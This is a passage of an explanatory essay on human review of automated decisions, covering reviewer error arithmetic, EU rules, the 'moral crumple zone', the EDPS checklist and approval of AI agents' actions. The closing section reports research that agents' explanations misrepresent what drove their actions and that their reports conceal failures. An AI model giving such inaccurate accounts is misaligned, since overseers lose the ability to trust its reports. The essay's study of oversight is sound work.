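Reviewing only the files people complain about gives a better result because those files are the most likely to contain a mistake. The reviewer would also have ten times as long for each one. Article 22 of the GDPR partly works this way, since it lets people ask for human intervention. But people must know that a computer was involved and be able to challenge the decision, and those in the worst difficulty may be the least likely to complain. Review by complaint also misses benefits paid by mistake, because nobody complains about them.

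A second reviewer can reduce or increase the number of wrong decisions, depending on the rule for disagreements. Suppose two such reviewers read all 1,000 files and err independently. If either can overturn a decision, they correct 15 of the 20 mistakes but add about 19.5 new ones, leaving 24.5 wrong decisions. If both must agree before a decision changes, they correct only five but add almost none, leaving about 15.1.

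The AI Act requires a second person in one situation, when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by face. Nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either can block it. That makes sense if stopping an innocent person is much worse than missing a match. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so the safeguard may be missing where a mistake would be most serious.

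### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who rarely improves decisions may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EDPS quotes Elish.

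Elish's examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where misleading displays or warnings contributed to mistakes by the people at the controls. The idea fits less well where the person had effective control, as at Munich, where the pilots could have pressed the disconnect switch.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over the Tempe crash. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator deserved some of the blame, but had no control over Uber's decisions to delay emergency braking and to put only one person in the car.

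An office reviewer's signature can have a similar effect. Suppose an official has two minutes per file and a manager who discourages changes. If the official approves a wrong refusal, the agency can say that a trained person considered the case, and the supplier can say that its software only gave advice. Wilson and colleagues point out that a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. That exclusion would have given suppliers a reason to add a person to the process, however little that person could do.

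Removing all responsibility from reviewers would be a mistake, because volunteers in earlier experiments made fewer errors when they had to answer for their decisions. It would be fairer to match reviewers' responsibility to their control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven link the two in their account of meaningful human control, which Liu and Xu summarise. On that account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons for and against acting, and is in some sense the person's own. An official who must approve 200 files a day, regardless of their contents, hardly meets either condition.

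### What a reviewer needs

Organisations have little tested guidance on how to improve human review. The American digital rights group CDT (2025) found a "dearth of research" on what human oversight of AI should look like in practice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is one of the most concrete sets of proposals. It is a non-binding self-assessment for EU institutions, and it gives no evidence that institutions that satisfy every item make better decisions. But many of its items match problems seen in cockpits and control rooms.

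Reviewers need information the computer did not supply. They might read the original documents, speak to the applicant or check a disputed fact with an employer. They should also form a view before seeing the computer's answer, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. This takes about as long as deciding without the computer, so an organisation may have time to do it only for a sample of files or for the most serious decisions. The checklist also recommends showing reviewers how confident the system is in its output. A low figure could draw their attention to a doubtful case, but a high one could discourage them from checking, and software can report high confidence in a wrong answer when its designers did not foresee the case.

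Reviewers also need enough time. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, with no other duties during a review. An organisation can easily check whether its limit is realistic. If reading a file properly takes 15 minutes, a reviewer can read at most 28 in a seven-hour day, so someone who approves 200 in that time is not reading them properly.

Reviewers need more authority than the ability to override individual decisions. When Britain's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that it had no power to change how the algorithm was used. The checklist would let reviewers halt an entire system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspected a general fault. This is a useful addition because correcting one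 file at a time does not help if the software makes the same mistake in every file.

Reviewers' practice should include deciding cases without the computer. The checklist recommends testing this periodically, which would show whether they still have the skill to disagree with the computer. It also recommends planting artificial errors among real cases to keep reviewers alert. If a reviewer misses a planted error, someone has to remove it before it reaches a real applicant.

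Planted errors also help measure how well the reviewer is doing. Many organisations could easily count how often reviewers override the system, but that number can be misleading. The reviewer in the example above overturns 19.8 decisions, almost exactly the number that were wrong, but about half of those changes are mistakes. A manager who saw only the totals might think the reviewer was perfect. The EDPS suggests tracking the error detection rate as well as the override rate, and an organisation would also need to know how many overrides were wrong.

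Even a careful audit may not settle whether a review helps. Suppose a reviewer catches 25 of 50 planted errors and wrongly overturns ten of 1,000 decisions known to be correct. The true detection rate is probably between 36 and 64 per cent, and the true rate of wrongful overturning is probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. If 20 in every 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, the review adds more errors than it corrects once the reviewer overturns more than about 1.02 per cent of correct decisions. That threshold lies inside the range for wrongful overturning, so the audit cannot show whether the reviewer reduces or increases the number of errors. It would still detect a reviewer who misses almost every error.

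Organisations have to repeat these measurements whenever they update the software, because a reviewer who improved the old version's decisions may worsen those of a better version. The EDPS recommends reviewing the oversight arrangements after every update. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human correction is not ready for use.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

The same problems now affect users of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out a series of actions, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Many agents ask the user to approve actions as they go. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a familiar reason for human supervision. Developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might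 take or every way it might go wrong.

The paper argues that current designs make it hard for users to supervise agents. Agents produce plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than a user can read them, and users who see one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. It is a position paper and relies partly on users' own reports, so it does not show how many harmful actions people approve.

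Attention probably fades because users review many requests and few are harmful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 would do serious harm. The user would see a harmful request about once every ten working days. At ten seconds per request, the user would spend more than half an hour a day on approvals.

If the agent asked only about actions that are hard to undo, and there were ten of these a day, the user could spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time. But the software would then have to identify these actions, just as a driverless taxi must recognise when it needs help.

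The user also needs information from a source other than the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that agents' explanations can misrepresent what drove their actions, and that their reports can conceal failures. Before approving a change to a set of files, the user should therefore see a list of the actual changes, not just the agent's summary. A separate program could produce this list.

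Keeping a person in control is easier with a software agent than in an aircraft, because the user can usually pause the agent without immediate danger. Stopping it halfway through a task, such as moving customer records, may still leave the records in disorder. Developers can reduce that risk by having the agent work on a copy until the user accepts the result. They can also withhold permissions, such as access to a bank account, to prevent some harmful actions even when the user is too tired to catch them.

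Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations using agents rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep their skill in the task itself. A programmer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to judge an agent's code, much as Bainbridge feared for plant operators.

Poor approvals could also affect later versions of the software, because developers often train models on people's responses. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop. If tired users approve bad actions and developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, training could make the next model more likely to repeat the bad actions. Developers could guard against this by having experts recheck a sample of approved actions before using them for training.
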